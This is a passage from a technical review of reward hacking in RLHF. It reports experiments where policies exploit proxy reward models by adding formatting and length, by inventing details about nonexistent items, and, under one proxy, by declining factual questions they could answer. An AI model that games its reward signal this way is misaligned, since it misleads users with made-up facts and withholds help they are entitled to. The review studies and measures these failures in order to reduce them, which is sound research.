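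| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

With 200 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of two to four percentage points. The rise from 57.5% to 61.0% could be chance, but the jump for lists at 0.14% (about 100 pairs) could not.

So few pairs could have such an effect because the other pairs contained no examples of the format and so left its reward undetermined. In the planted pairs, the responses differed only in format, so the reward model could lower its loss on them only by scoring the format higher. The experiment therefore does not show that 1% of biased labels can outweigh conflicting labels in the other 99%.

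Ordinary preference data may not counteract the bias either. Lists appear in 34.5% of UltraFeedback's preferred answers and 27.9% of its rejected ones. When the team left the formatted responses in, the reward model chose bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) repeats the recipe with 0.7% planted bold pairs and 1.4% planted list pairs, and reports the same two figures for a standard reward model.

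These percentages measure how often format decides between otherwise identical answers, but not how large a difference in content it could outweigh, because even a tiny bonus for bold text would make the bold answer score higher in every test pair. The size of the bias becomes clearer when a policy is optimised against the reward model.

### From the reward model to the policy

Zhang and colleagues first used best-of-n with an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model and the reward model trained with both kinds of planted pairs. As n rose from 1 to 256, the share of answers with bold text grew from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Selection with the reward model trained without planted pairs also increased formatting, but usually by less.

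Next they trained policies from a supervised Llama model that seldom used bold text. The same reward model, trained on data with 2.1% planted pairs in total, labelled responses for two versions of DPO and scored responses for PPO. Offline DPO used only responses from the starting model, while iterative DPO sampled new responses from the current policy in each of three rounds. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates, judged by GPT-4, and accuracy on GSM8K.

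| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

The two methods that kept sampling from the current policy increased formatting most. Once a policy writes more bold text, the biased reward model can favour it again in the policy's new responses. After one round with 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO used about as much formatting as offline DPO did after 60,000 prompts.

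Most of these policy results involve more than 1% planted pairs. Two additional iterative DPO runs used less, one with 0.35% bold pairs and the other with 0.7% list pairs. Zhang and colleagues count both as runs in which training amplified the format.

The planted pairs cannot account for all of the formatting. The team also evaluated a published policy that others had trained by iterative DPO from the same starting model, using a reward model trained on more preference data and no planted pairs. That policy used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any policy in the table. The online experiments had no control run using the reward model trained without the planted pairs, so they cannot separate the effect of those pairs from biases already present in the preference data or the reward model.

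They also do not show a general fall in quality. AlpacaEval 2 scores rose for every policy, although the judge's bias towards bold text and lists may have contributed. GSM8K accuracy, which does not depend on such a judge, improved with both versions of DPO and fell with PPO. A policy can evidently learn a useless habit while improving in other ways, and an average quality score may not reveal the habit.

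Deleting every pair with a formatted response removed almost all of the bias, but also 57% of the data. The resulting reward model was less accurate on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs for reward models, and its score on the difficult chat questions fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format. An extra term in the loss penalises the model when its quality score rises or falls with the amount of formatting. The preference for bold text fell to 50.5% and for lists to 53.0%, and the model scored 72.8% on the same chat questions. This method requires developers to know which format to look for and to be able to count it.

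## One optimiser, several starting models and two datasets

The same training recipe can raise quality for one starting model and lower it for another. Ono and colleagues developed a method for reducing reward hacking and compared it with ordinary optimisation on two datasets, using two sizes of model from each of two families. The ordinary runs served only as a baseline, but they help show how much over-optimisation depends on the starting model and the dataset.

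### The design and the baseline results

The team used the usual gold-model design and fine-tuned the starting models on each dataset's reference responses. In the runs below, each proxy shared a base model with its policy, and the team trained the policy with Dr. GRPO on eight responses per prompt. The win rates are against the reference responses, as judged by the gold model.

| Dataset and policy | Starting model | After Dr. GRPO | Gold model | KL penalty weight | Steps |
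|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 ± 0.2% | 21.0 ± 5.4% | Skywork | 0.01 | 2,000 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3 ± 0.3% | 66.9 ± 3.1% | Skywork | 0.1 | 500 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 ± 0.4% | 63.6 ± 6.5% | GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.005 | 2,000 |
| TL;DR, Qwen 3B | 35.6 ± 0.4% | 89.9 ± 2.3% | GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.01 | 500 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8 ± 0.7% | 26.9 ± 5.1% | Skywork | not listed | 500 |
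| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 47.9 ± 0.6% | 42.3 ± 4.0% | GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.01 | 500 |

Skywork is an 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama, and GPT-4.1 Nano is a small OpenAI model. The standard deviations were calculated over three seeds. Each seed had its own starting model, preference pairs, proxy and policy, so the spread cannot be traced to one stage.

### What changes along with the starting model

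On TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B gained 40 percentage points in win rate by the end of training and Pythia 1B only five. This difference may overstate Qwen's advantage as a starting point, because Pythia 1B had also gained 40 points partway through training, when its win rate peaked at 55.8%, and then lost most of them. The Qwen run had less opportunity to decline. Its KL penalty was ten times as strong, and it lasted a quarter as many steps because its proxy reward levelled off sooner.

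Ono and colleagues always trained the policy against a proxy from the same model family, so the proxy also changed with the policy. Averaged over training, the Pythia 1B proxy agreed with the gold model on 52.9% of pairs of the policy's current responses, barely better than chance, while the Qwen 1.5B proxy agreed on 65.8%. The runs therefore do not show whether Qwen did better because of the policy or the proxy.

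Other runs on Pythia 1B suggest that the proxy was the main problem. Dr. GRPO finished at 63.3% when the team trained the proxy on five times as much preference data, and at 57.6% when they kept the original amount but retrained the proxy during policy training, using Ackermann and colleagues' method. DPO, which has no separate proxy, reached 49.2%. Pythia 1B could evidently learn to write much better summaries than the baseline run produced.

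The larger policies also had a different gold model, which complicates comparisons between sizes. When GPT-4.1 Nano judged the Pythia 1B policies that Skywork had scored, the win rate rose from 21.0% to 28.6% for Dr. GRPO and from 60.0% to 78.5% for the team's own method. Changing the judge can therefore shift a win rate by 18.5 points. This cannot explain the whole gap between the two Pythia sizes, but the gold model also labelled the preference pairs, so the proxies had learned different preferences too.

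The two Qwen policies allow a cleaner comparison of the datasets because both were run on TL;DR and AlpacaFarm. The optimiser improved both policies on TL;DR and harmed both on AlpacaFarm. AlpacaFarm covers many kinds of request, so its proxies had more to learn, probably from fewer examples. The team used 116,000 training prompts from TL;DR and 10,000 from AlpacaFarm. They trained the AlpacaFarm proxies on three epochs of pairs to narrow the gap, but three pairs per prompt would still make only 30,000 pairs.

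Good results are possible with Pythia 1B and on AlpacaFarm. Ackermann and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Ono's, started from almost the same win rates as Ono's group, and ordinary reinforcement learning raised them to 62.9% with Pythia 1B on TL;DR and 66.1% with Qwen 1.5B on AlpacaFarm. Ackermann's group had trained its proxies on more than twice as many pairs, which may explain some of the difference, since Ono and colleagues also saw better results with more data. The two groups' algorithms and settings also differed, so the number of pairs may not be the only reason.

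The baseline results also depend on information that a developer would not have. For the two smaller policies, the team tried six KL penalty weights from 0 to 0.2 and kept the one with the highest gold win rate on the evaluation prompts. The 21.0% for Pythia 1B is therefore the best final result of six, although they tried no weights between 0.01 and 0.1. For the larger policies, they used a single weight without a search.

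### How a wrong sign reinforces a bad response

Ono and colleagues assume that reward hacking often comes from a wrong sign in the advantage, which is a response's proxy score minus the average score of its group. Training then reinforces a response it should have discouraged.

The size of an error matters too, because a larger error shifts the group average more. If the proxy overrates one of eight responses by 8 points, the average rises by 1 point, and any other response that was less than 1 point above the old average now has a negative advantage. The team acknowledges that its method does not directly address such errors.

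Their method, sign-certified policy optimisation (SignCert-PO), estimates how easily each sign could flip. The last layer of the proxy calculates a score as

r = w · h + b,

where h is a list of numbers, or features, that the rest of the network produces for the response, w holds the weight of each feature, and b is a constant. Write h̄ for the average of h over the group. The constant cancels when the group average is subtracted, which leaves

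A = w · (h − h̄).

Now suppose the correct weights are w + δ. The advantage then changes by δ · (h − h̄). For a δ of a given length, the change is largest when δ points along h − h̄, and its size is then ‖δ‖ · ‖h − h̄‖. The smallest error in the weights that could bring the advantage to zero therefore has length

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The team calls Δ the certified sign-preservation radius. If the weights could be wrong by up to ε, the most cautious estimate of the advantage moves A towards zero, and possibly past it, by ε‖h − h̄‖. This is the same as multiplying A by the weight

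1 − ε/Δ.

In this invented example, a proxy scores three summaries on two features, how informative and how emphatic they are, with weights of 1 and 0.5. True quality depends only on how informative a summary is, so the correct weights are 1 and 0. Let ε be 0.5.

| Summary | h − h̄ | Proxy advantage | True advantage | Δ | Weight | Adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Informative | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
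| B. Emphatic but uninformative | (−1, 4) | 1 | −1 | 0.24 | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| C. Flat and uninformative | (−1, −4) | −3 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | −0.94 |

The proxy would reinforce B, which is worse than average. B also has the smallest radius. It differs from the group average as much as C does, but B's emphasis raises its score and its lack of information lowers it, so the two effects partly cancel. In C, both differences lower the score. The adjustment reverses B's sign and leaves the other two unchanged.

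In practice, the team chooses ε separately for each batch so that a fixed share q of the responses has a radius below ε. At q = 0.4, the method reverses the proxy's judgement on 40% of responses and relies on it to varying degrees for the rest.

Since A is the product of w and h − h̄, the radius equals the norm of w multiplied by the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two. The radius therefore depends on the direction in which a response differs from its group, but not on how far it differs. If the proxy's main mistake is to reward length, w will point mostly towards length. An absurdly long answer will then have one of the largest radii in its group, and the method would treat the mistake as reliable.

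The method also assumes that only the last layer is wrong. Allowing errors in every layer would require a separate gradient calculation for each response, which used too much memory. The team proves that, to a first approximation, allowing these extra errors can only make the radius smaller. They also added random noise to all the proxy's weights and recorded how often each sign stayed the same. This frequency had a rank correlation of 0.72 with Δ, so the last-layer radius is a fair guide to which signs change easily. A stable sign can still be wrong, although signs with a larger radius agreed with the gold model more often.

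### How well the method worked

In the main experiments, the team compared SignCert-PO with plain Dr. GRPO, the ensemble of three proxies discussed earlier, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) and AdvPO. BSPO discourages responses that the starting model would rarely write, and AdvPO lowers rewards where the proxy's features suggest uncertainty. The team found no public code for BSPO or AdvPO, so they wrote their own versions. Results without a standard deviation come from one seed.

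| Dataset and policy | Dr. GRPO | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 21.0 ± 5.4% | 40.4 ± 1.2% | 47.0 ± 2.6% | **60.0 ± 2.0%** |
| TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | 66.9 ± 3.1% | **78.3 ± 0.7%** | 58.1 ± 1.0% | 66.0 ± 1.9% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6 ± 6.5% | 50.0% | 69.1% | **72.0 ± 4.2%** |
| TL;DR, Qwen 3B | 89.9 ± 2.3% | 63.1% | 90.0% | **91.2 ± 0.8%** |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 26.9 ± 5.1% | 31.3% | 36.0 ± 7.0% | **48.6 ± 2.1%** |
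| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 42.3 ± 4.0% | 43.8% | 48.6 ± 0.9% | **50.8 ± 3.4%** |

No method was best from every starting model. SignCert-PO helped most where Dr. GRPO had done badly. On AlpacaFarm, Dr. GRPO made the starting model worse, while SignCert-PO improved it modestly. On Qwen 1.5B summaries, SignCert-PO did no better than Dr. GRPO and finished 12 points behind BSPO. However, BSPO left both larger TL;DR policies worse than Dr. GRPO did.

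The wrong-sign explanation fits several measurements. As the Dr. GRPO policy moved away from the starting model, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's responses fell towards 50%, and a growing share of advantages had the wrong sign. With SignCert-PO, accuracy stayed around 60%. But drifting into unfamiliar text would itself cause sign errors, so they could be a result of the drift as well as its cause. A more direct test would use the gold model to correct only the wrong signs.

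The results for different values of q make the link look less simple. Proxy accuracy here is an average over training.

| Share of signs reversed (q) | Proxy accuracy, Pythia 1B | Win rate, Pythia 1B | Win rate, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 52.9% | 21.0% | 66.9% |
| 0.1 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 66.0% |
| 0.2 | 60.3% | 30.1% | 65.1% |
| 0.3 | 62.1% | 49.8% | 63.7% |
| 0.4 | 62.8% | 60.0% | 60.1% |
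| 0.5 | 64.6% | 53.4% | 53.6% |

At q = 0.1, average accuracy on Pythia 1B rose by almost 8 points, but the win rate did not improve. Between 0.1 and 0.4, accuracy hardly changed while the win rate tripled. Higher proxy accuracy alone therefore does not explain the gain. The best value of q differed greatly between the two models, and the team used the gold model to find it. On the larger policies, the team could choose among several values of q for SignCert-PO but had only one penalty weight for Dr. GRPO. This difference could account for a lead as small as the one on Qwen 3B.

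SignCert-PO's re-weighting still needed a KL penalty. On Pythia 1B, gold reward collapsed under both SignCert-PO and Dr. GRPO when the penalty weight was 0.001. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO had the higher gold reward and win rate. Gold reward in the Dr. GRPO run peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats, so stopping early would have preserved much of it, but even that peak was below SignCert-PO's final gold reward.

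Adding preference data changed the results as much as changing the method did. In the next table, each epoch adds about 116,000 pairs, and the SignCert-PO figures are for the best value of q. The runs with more than one epoch used a single seed.

| Epochs of preference data | Pythia 1B, Dr. GRPO | Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO | Qwen 1.5B, Dr. GRPO | Qwen 1.5B, SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0% | 60.0% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
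| 5 | 63.3% | 68.0% | 94.5% | 95.9% |
| 10 | 55.3% | 77.9% | 94.3% | 95.7% |
| 20 | 64.1% | 56.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

On both models, Dr. GRPO with five epochs of data beat SignCert-PO with one. Ono and colleagues conclude that their method helps most when data are scarce and does no harm when the proxy is reliable. The exception is the last Pythia result, where SignCert-PO finished 8 points behind. The team attributes the weaker results at the largest data sizes to overfitted proxies.

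### Starting without supervised fine-tuning

The most extreme change to the starting model is to leave out supervised fine-tuning. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model adapted to Chinese. They usually started from a model fine-tuned on a million instruction examples. When they ran PPO directly on the pretrained model instead, its language ability deteriorated severely, and they concluded that supervised fine-tuning was indispensable.

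This failure was different from over-optimisation. The policy without fine-tuning ended with lower proxy rewards than the fine-tuned policy, so it had not learned to exploit the proxy. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar failure that may explain this one, in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to produce business-process diagrams in a strict format. Without fine-tuning on that format, all the model's attempts were about equally poor, so comparing them within a group gave it almost nothing to learn from. It still learned to keep its diagrams simple, which did not depend on the format.

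### Changing the starting model but not the proxy

Most small-model experiments train a new proxy for each starting model. Few tests keep the learned proxy fixed and change only the starting model. The closest is in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* by Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), who used four public reward models as proxies and a fifth as the gold model. They optimised several starting models against each proxy with RLOO, running each combination three times.

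Two of the starting models came from the same pretrained network, Llama 3.2 1B. The team fine-tuned one on UltraFeedback and used Meta's instruction-tuned version as the other. The table shows the gain in gold reward.

| Starting model | GRM-Gemma 2B | GRM-Llama 3B | Tulu 8B | RM-Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, fine-tuned | **0.176** | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | 0.280 | 0.278 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
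| Llama 1B, Meta's version | 0.105 | **0.124** | 0.097 | 0.101 |

With the fine-tuned Llama model, the gain from the Tulu proxy was 0.042 larger than the gain from GRM-Llama, but with Meta's version it was 0.027 smaller. Both differences exceed the standard deviations between runs, which were at most 0.014 for these two models. A developer therefore cannot rank proxies without knowing which model will train on them. The rows are not directly comparable, because the team measured rewards in standard deviations of each starting model's own scores.

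Razin and colleagues explain such reversals by reward variance, meaning how much the proxy's scores differ between a model's responses to the same prompt. If the scores are nearly equal, the optimiser gets only a weak signal, even if the proxy ranks every response correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time. On the scale used in the experiment, the variance was 0.50 to 0.64 for the fine-tuned Llama model and 0.26 to 0.34 for Meta's version, which fits the slower progress of Meta's version.

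How much of the proxy gain carried over to gold gain depended more on the proxy than on the starting model, and variance does not explain it. With the two GRM proxies, each standard deviation of proxy gain brought 0.53 to 0.57 standard deviations of gold gain for all three starting models. With RM-Gemma, the least accurate proxy, it brought only 0.23 to 0.31. The ratios varied more with starting models of about 3 billion parameters, but RM-Gemma still had the lowest ratio for each.

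These runs were short, with one pass through about 8,300 prompts, and the comparison covers only the final gains. They do not show whether one starting model would peak sooner or decline faster than another. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tracked the decline of policies from different starting points, but it retrained the proxy before each restart.

Researchers have studied the supervised stage more closely in mathematics, where a program can check answers and no learned proxy is needed. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) varied the examples and the number of epochs in supervised fine-tuning, then applied the same reinforcement learning to every resulting model. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy before reinforcement learning explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy afterwards. Repeating the same examples for more epochs often improved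 a model at first but reduced its later gains from reinforcement learning. The share of problems a model solved at least once in 64 attempts was a better predictor. In the Llama runs that varied the number of examples and epochs, its rank correlation with the final result was 0.95, compared with 0.75 for ordinary accuracy.

Other experiments give conflicting results on how much supervised fine-tuning is best. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that fine-tuning a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model for more steps on general instructions led to worse results after reinforcement learning. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained models to navigate software screens, and the model with one epoch of fine-tuning started with a lower reward than those with up to five epochs but finished with the highest. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) instead reports a sharp improvement once fine-tuning reached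 about 2,000 steps, and *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that stronger starting models mostly stayed ahead. A model may need enough fine-tuning to learn the skills that reinforcement learning builds on, but going too far may leave its answers with too little variety.

With a learned proxy, a starting model with more varied responses gives the optimiser more good answers to reinforce, but the variety could also do harm by giving the optimiser more chances to find an answer that the proxy overrates. Testing this would require several checkpoints from one supervised run, a single proxy trained on responses from all of them, and enough optimisation for gold reward to fall.

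## What policies learn from proxies of different model families

Razin and colleagues found that the best proxy for one starting model may not be the best for another, but their runs were too short to show over-optimisation. In October 2026 Wang and colleagues published longer runs in which they trained two policies from different model families, each against the same two proxies. Their results help to separate the effect of the policy from that of the proxy. They also examined what the trained policies had learned to write.

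### The crossed design

The base models were Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 1B. All three had the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 conversations. Each then generated an equal share of the responses in the common pool of preference pairs, so no proxy was trained only on responses from its own family.

Trained on 20,000 pairs from the pool, the Qwen proxies agreed with the gold score on 86.6% of unseen pairs, the Llama proxies on 79.7% and the OLMo proxies on 78.6%. For reinforcement learning, the team matched a Llama proxy's accuracy of 79.8% with a Qwen proxy trained on only 3,000 pairs.

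They then trained the Qwen and Llama policies against each of the two proxies with RLOO, using three seeds for each of the four combinations. Every run lasted 600 steps, with eight responses to each of 64 prompts per step and a KL penalty weight of 0.005. They used OLMo only in the best-of-n tests.

The three seeds varied only the policy training, so the reinforcement learning results for the Qwen and Llama proxies come from just one reward model per family. The Qwen proxy was also trained on about a seventh as many pairs as the Llama proxy. A difference between the two could therefore come from their pretraining, their reward-model seeds or the number of pairs they were trained on.

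Other evidence makes an effect of pretraining plausible. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. In an example from the team's earlier work, the same developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the one built on Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues found similar differences across ten public reward models and in new ones that they trained with identical data and settings. They traced the differences to the probabilities that the pretrained models assign to such words. One-word answers are far from ordinary use, but the result shows that shared preference data does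 not erase what a reward model inherits from its base model.

### The unbacked share

To put proxy and gold scores on one scale, Wang and colleagues shifted and rescaled each reward model so that the starting models' responses had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then calculated how much of a policy's proxy gain had no matching gold gain. They call this the capture index, but a plainer name is the unbacked share:

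unbacked share = 1 − (gain in gold score / gain in proxy score).

When the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy, its average gold score rose from about 0.5 to 1.7, a gain of 1.2. The proxy score rose by about 2.0, so the unbacked share was roughly 1 − 1.2/2.0, or 40%. The share is zero if the gold score rises as much as the proxy score, 100% if the gold score does not rise at all, and above 100% if it falls. It is negative if the gold score rises more than the proxy score. The team calculated the share only for proxy gains of at least 0.25, because dividing by a small gain gives unstable results.

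Some of the unbacked share would appear even if a policy exploited no particular weakness in its proxy. The two proxies each had a correlation of 0.71 with the gold score. If the scores were normally distributed, a response one standard deviation higher on the proxy would average about 0.7 standard deviations higher on the gold score. This shrinkage, known as regressional Goodhart, would by itself leave about 30% of the gain unbacked. The table of unbacked shares shows values close to that for best-of-n.

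| Policy | Proxy | Best-of-n at 4 nats | Reinforcement learning at 4 nats | Reinforcement learning after 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 24% | 14% | 41% |
| Qwen | Llama | 28% | −14% | 43% |
| Llama | Qwen | 37% | 45% | 61% |
| Llama | Llama | 34% | 17% | 66% |

Early in training, reinforcement learning was more efficient than best-of-n in three of the four combinations of policy and proxy. The unbacked gain built up later. In one run with the Qwen policy and Qwen proxy, the unbacked share of the gain rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600.

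The final shares depended much more on the policy than on the proxy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Llama starting model was weaker and had less real quality to gain from training, but they did not test this explanation. The Llama policies also drifted further, to 179 and 261 nats, compared with 112 and 119 for the Qwen policies. Greater drift cannot fully explain the difference, because at 4 nats the Llama policy's share was already 31 percentage points higher with either proxy. The two models also differ in size and pretraining, so a fair test of their explanation would start from weaker and stronger versions of the same model.

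Under best-of-n, the amount of preference data mattered far more than the policy family. The team trained proxies from all three families on 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 pairs and applied best-of-64 to all nine combinations of policy and proxy family. The average unbacked share fell from 42% with 5,000 pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. At each amount of data, the averages for the three policy families differed by at most seven percentage points. The team did not repeat the comparison with reinforcement learning, where policies had more opportunity to find errors that the extra data might not correct.

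### Formatting and length

To find out what the proxies overrated, Wang and colleagues looked for pairs of responses to the same prompt that had nearly equal gold scores but very different proxy scores. They used Gemma 4, a Google model, to describe how the responses in 228 such pairs differed, then grouped the descriptions by topic. Five features appeared mainly in the responses with higher proxy scores: structured formatting, bulleted key points, closing summaries, lists of outside resources, and disclaimers. Self-praise was rare, and no response addressed the grader.

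The team then wrote eight programs that each remove one kind of feature and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Suppose a formatted answer has a proxy score of 2.0 and a gold score of 1.2, and its plain version scores 1.5 and 1.0. Removing the formatting narrows the gap from 0.8 to 0.5, so formatting accounts for 0.3 of it. The next table shows the average reduction as a share of the gap's average growth during training. The last column comes from a separate estimate of the effect of length.

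| Policy | Proxy | Formatting | All eight features | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 30% | 22% |
| Llama | Qwen | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Qwen | Llama | at most 4% | 6% | 30% |
| Llama | Llama | at most 4% | 9% | 22% |

Formatting alone can account for more of the gap than all eight features together, because removing some of the features widens it. In most combinations, closing summaries raised gold scores more than proxy scores.

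The Qwen policy learned during training to use formatting that raised its unbacked score. At step 100, removing the formatting still widened the gap, and best-of-n, which can only choose among the starting model's responses, gained no unbacked score from formatting. The Llama policy gained much less from formatting with the same proxy, so knowing what a proxy overrates is not enough to predict how much a given policy will exploit it.

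The programs hardly changed response length, so the team estimated the effect of length differently. Policies with different seeds answer the same prompt at different lengths at the same training step. The team measured how the gap between proxy and gold scores varied with these differences, then multiplied the result by the growth in length over training. Average response length rose from about 220 tokens to between 308 and 847, with the largest increase for the Qwen policy under the Llama proxy. The estimate is a correlation and overlaps with the effect of formatting, since responses with headed lists are usually longer.

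Gold scores rose slightly with length for the Qwen policies and fell for the Llama policies, perhaps because Qwen added useful material while Llama added padding. Correcting for length regardless of content can therefore make answers worse. When Wang and colleagues added a length penalty, the Qwen policy's answers shrank to 152 tokens. Judges preferred them to the starting model's answers on 60.4% of prompts, compared with 66.6% without the penalty, and the unbacked share rose from 41% to 60%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites similar results for two methods that remove length bias from the reward model itself. Both lowered its overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people prefer the longer answer.

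Checking some training responses against the gold models worked better. With the same expected penalty, checking 20% of them with small penalties raised the judges' preference to 71.4%, compared with 67.2% when 2% were checked with large penalties.

### Invented facts and unanswered questions

Formatting and length together explain at most about half of the unbacked gain. To look for changes in content, Wang and colleagues tested the starting models and the trained policies on two sets of questions unlike most of those in training. One set was about some 300 studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that do not exist, such as a "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". The honest answer to these is that the model cannot verify the item. The other set contained 300 factual questions with known answers. The table gives results for the neutral wording of those questions, without any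 hint from the user.

| Policy | Proxy | Invented details about nonexistent items | Left factual questions unanswered | Answered factual questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none (starting model) | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama | none (starting model) | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% | 2% |

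The proxy affected the learned behaviour more than the policy model did. When trained with the Qwen proxy, both policies answered almost everything and invented details nearly every time. With the Llama proxy, they usually explained how to look the answer up instead of giving it.

The low rates of invention under the Llama proxy are weak evidence of honesty, because the same policies also avoided questions that their starting models could answer. The Qwen policy was at least somewhat selective about which questions it avoided. It was right on about 64% of the questions it answered, compared with 46% for its starting model, so it had dropped more wrong answers than right ones. The Llama policy had almost stopped answering factual questions.

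The proxy scores help explain the difference. On the starting models' responses, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. The Llama proxy scored the two about equally when the Qwen model had written them, but scored invention 0.56 standard deviations higher when the Llama model had. Yet training against the Llama proxy reduced the Llama policy's inventions from 95% to 30%, so the gap between these two scores evidently doesn't fully explain what the policy learned. The policy may have found a third kind of response, such as advice on where to look, that scored higher than either. The team saved only the final policies, so the order in which these habits developed is unknown.

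Neither habit would be obvious from the average gold score, which improved in all four combinations. Few of the UltraFeedback prompts used for that average are about things that do not exist, so a policy can improve on most requests while becoming much less reliable on requests of that kind.

### Why sycophancy did not grow

The factual questions also came in versions where the user suggested an answer. Wang and colleagues measured sycophancy, here meaning following a wrong suggestion, by counting only responses that gave either the correct answer or the suggested wrong one. Among these, a wrong suggestion raised the share of wrong answers by 57 percentage points for the Qwen starting model and 64 points for the Llama one. After training, the increase was within nine points of its original value in every combination.

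The proxies overrated sycophantic answers. The gold scores of these answers were 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than those of other answers, but their proxy scores were about the same, differing by between −0.21 and +0.18. A policy therefore gained or lost almost no proxy reward by agreeing with the user.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves why such an error need not make the behaviour more common. Let p be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with a user's false belief. Under the ideal policy for a KL penalty of weight β, that share changes by

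p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average among the others, and Z is the average over all responses. Only the proxy score r appears in the formula. If p is 60% and the two groups have the same distribution of proxy scores, the share stays at 60% however bad the agreeing answers are. If the proxy gave every agreeing answer an extra half point, with β = 1, the share would rise to 71%.

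Agreement could become more common even when average scores are equal, because e^(r/β) gives most weight to the highest scores under strong optimisation, and a few agreeing answers might have exceptional proxy scores. Sycophancy may also have stayed stable because false premises are rare in UltraFeedback, so few training prompts could elicit it. Rarity cannot be the only explanation, because questions about nonexistent things are also rare there, and the answers to those changed greatly. Wang and colleagues expect sycophancy to grow under a proxy that scores agreement higher. The experiments in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggest that such proxies are common.

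### A small bonus for the proxy's own family

A policy and a proxy from the same family share a pretrained network and may share its weaknesses, which might make the proxy easier for that policy to exploit. Wang and colleagues found that proxies overrated their own family's responses, but only by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations. This excess was present before any optimisation and hardly changed up to best-of-256.

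The optimiser cannot exploit a constant bonus of this kind, because it does not change how a policy's own responses compare with one another. Under best-of-n, the unbacked share differed by at most 2.7 percentage points between proxies from the policy's own family and those from other families. Under reinforcement learning, the difference at 4 nats was 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −10 to +10, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

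Part of the same-family bonus arises because every proxy overrated text to which its own base model assigned high probability. After adjustment for gold score, the bonus was 0.11 for Llama but slightly negative for OLMo, so it does not hold for every family. It matters most when a developer uses one reward model to compare models from different families, because even a small constant added to one model's score can change the ranking.

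### Why gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing

In the four combinations, gold reward fell by no more than 0.10 standard deviations from its peak to the end of training. It had fallen much further in earlier experiments, and Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to their KL penalty. The table lists their results alongside others with different penalty weights.

| Experiment | Penalty weight | Gold reward |
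|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, main runs | 0.005 | Levelled off, with a final fall of 0.00 to 0.10 |
| Wang and colleagues, one seed each | 0.01 and 0.05 | Fell by at most 0.007 |
| Wang and colleagues, exploratory run | 0.001 | Fell by 0.067 |
| Ono and colleagues, Pythia 1B summaries | 0.01 | Peaked near 100 nats, then fell steeply |
| Ono and colleagues, Pythia 1B summaries | 0.001 | Collapsed |
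| Coste and colleagues, one proxy, noisy labels | below 0.2 | Rose, then fell |

The penalty weights are not directly comparable between teams. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a weaker penalty went with a larger fall, as their explanation predicts. But cutting the penalty to a fifth, at 0.001, did not produce a collapse, and the fall was still within the range of the main runs. The result at 0.001 comes from one exploratory run.

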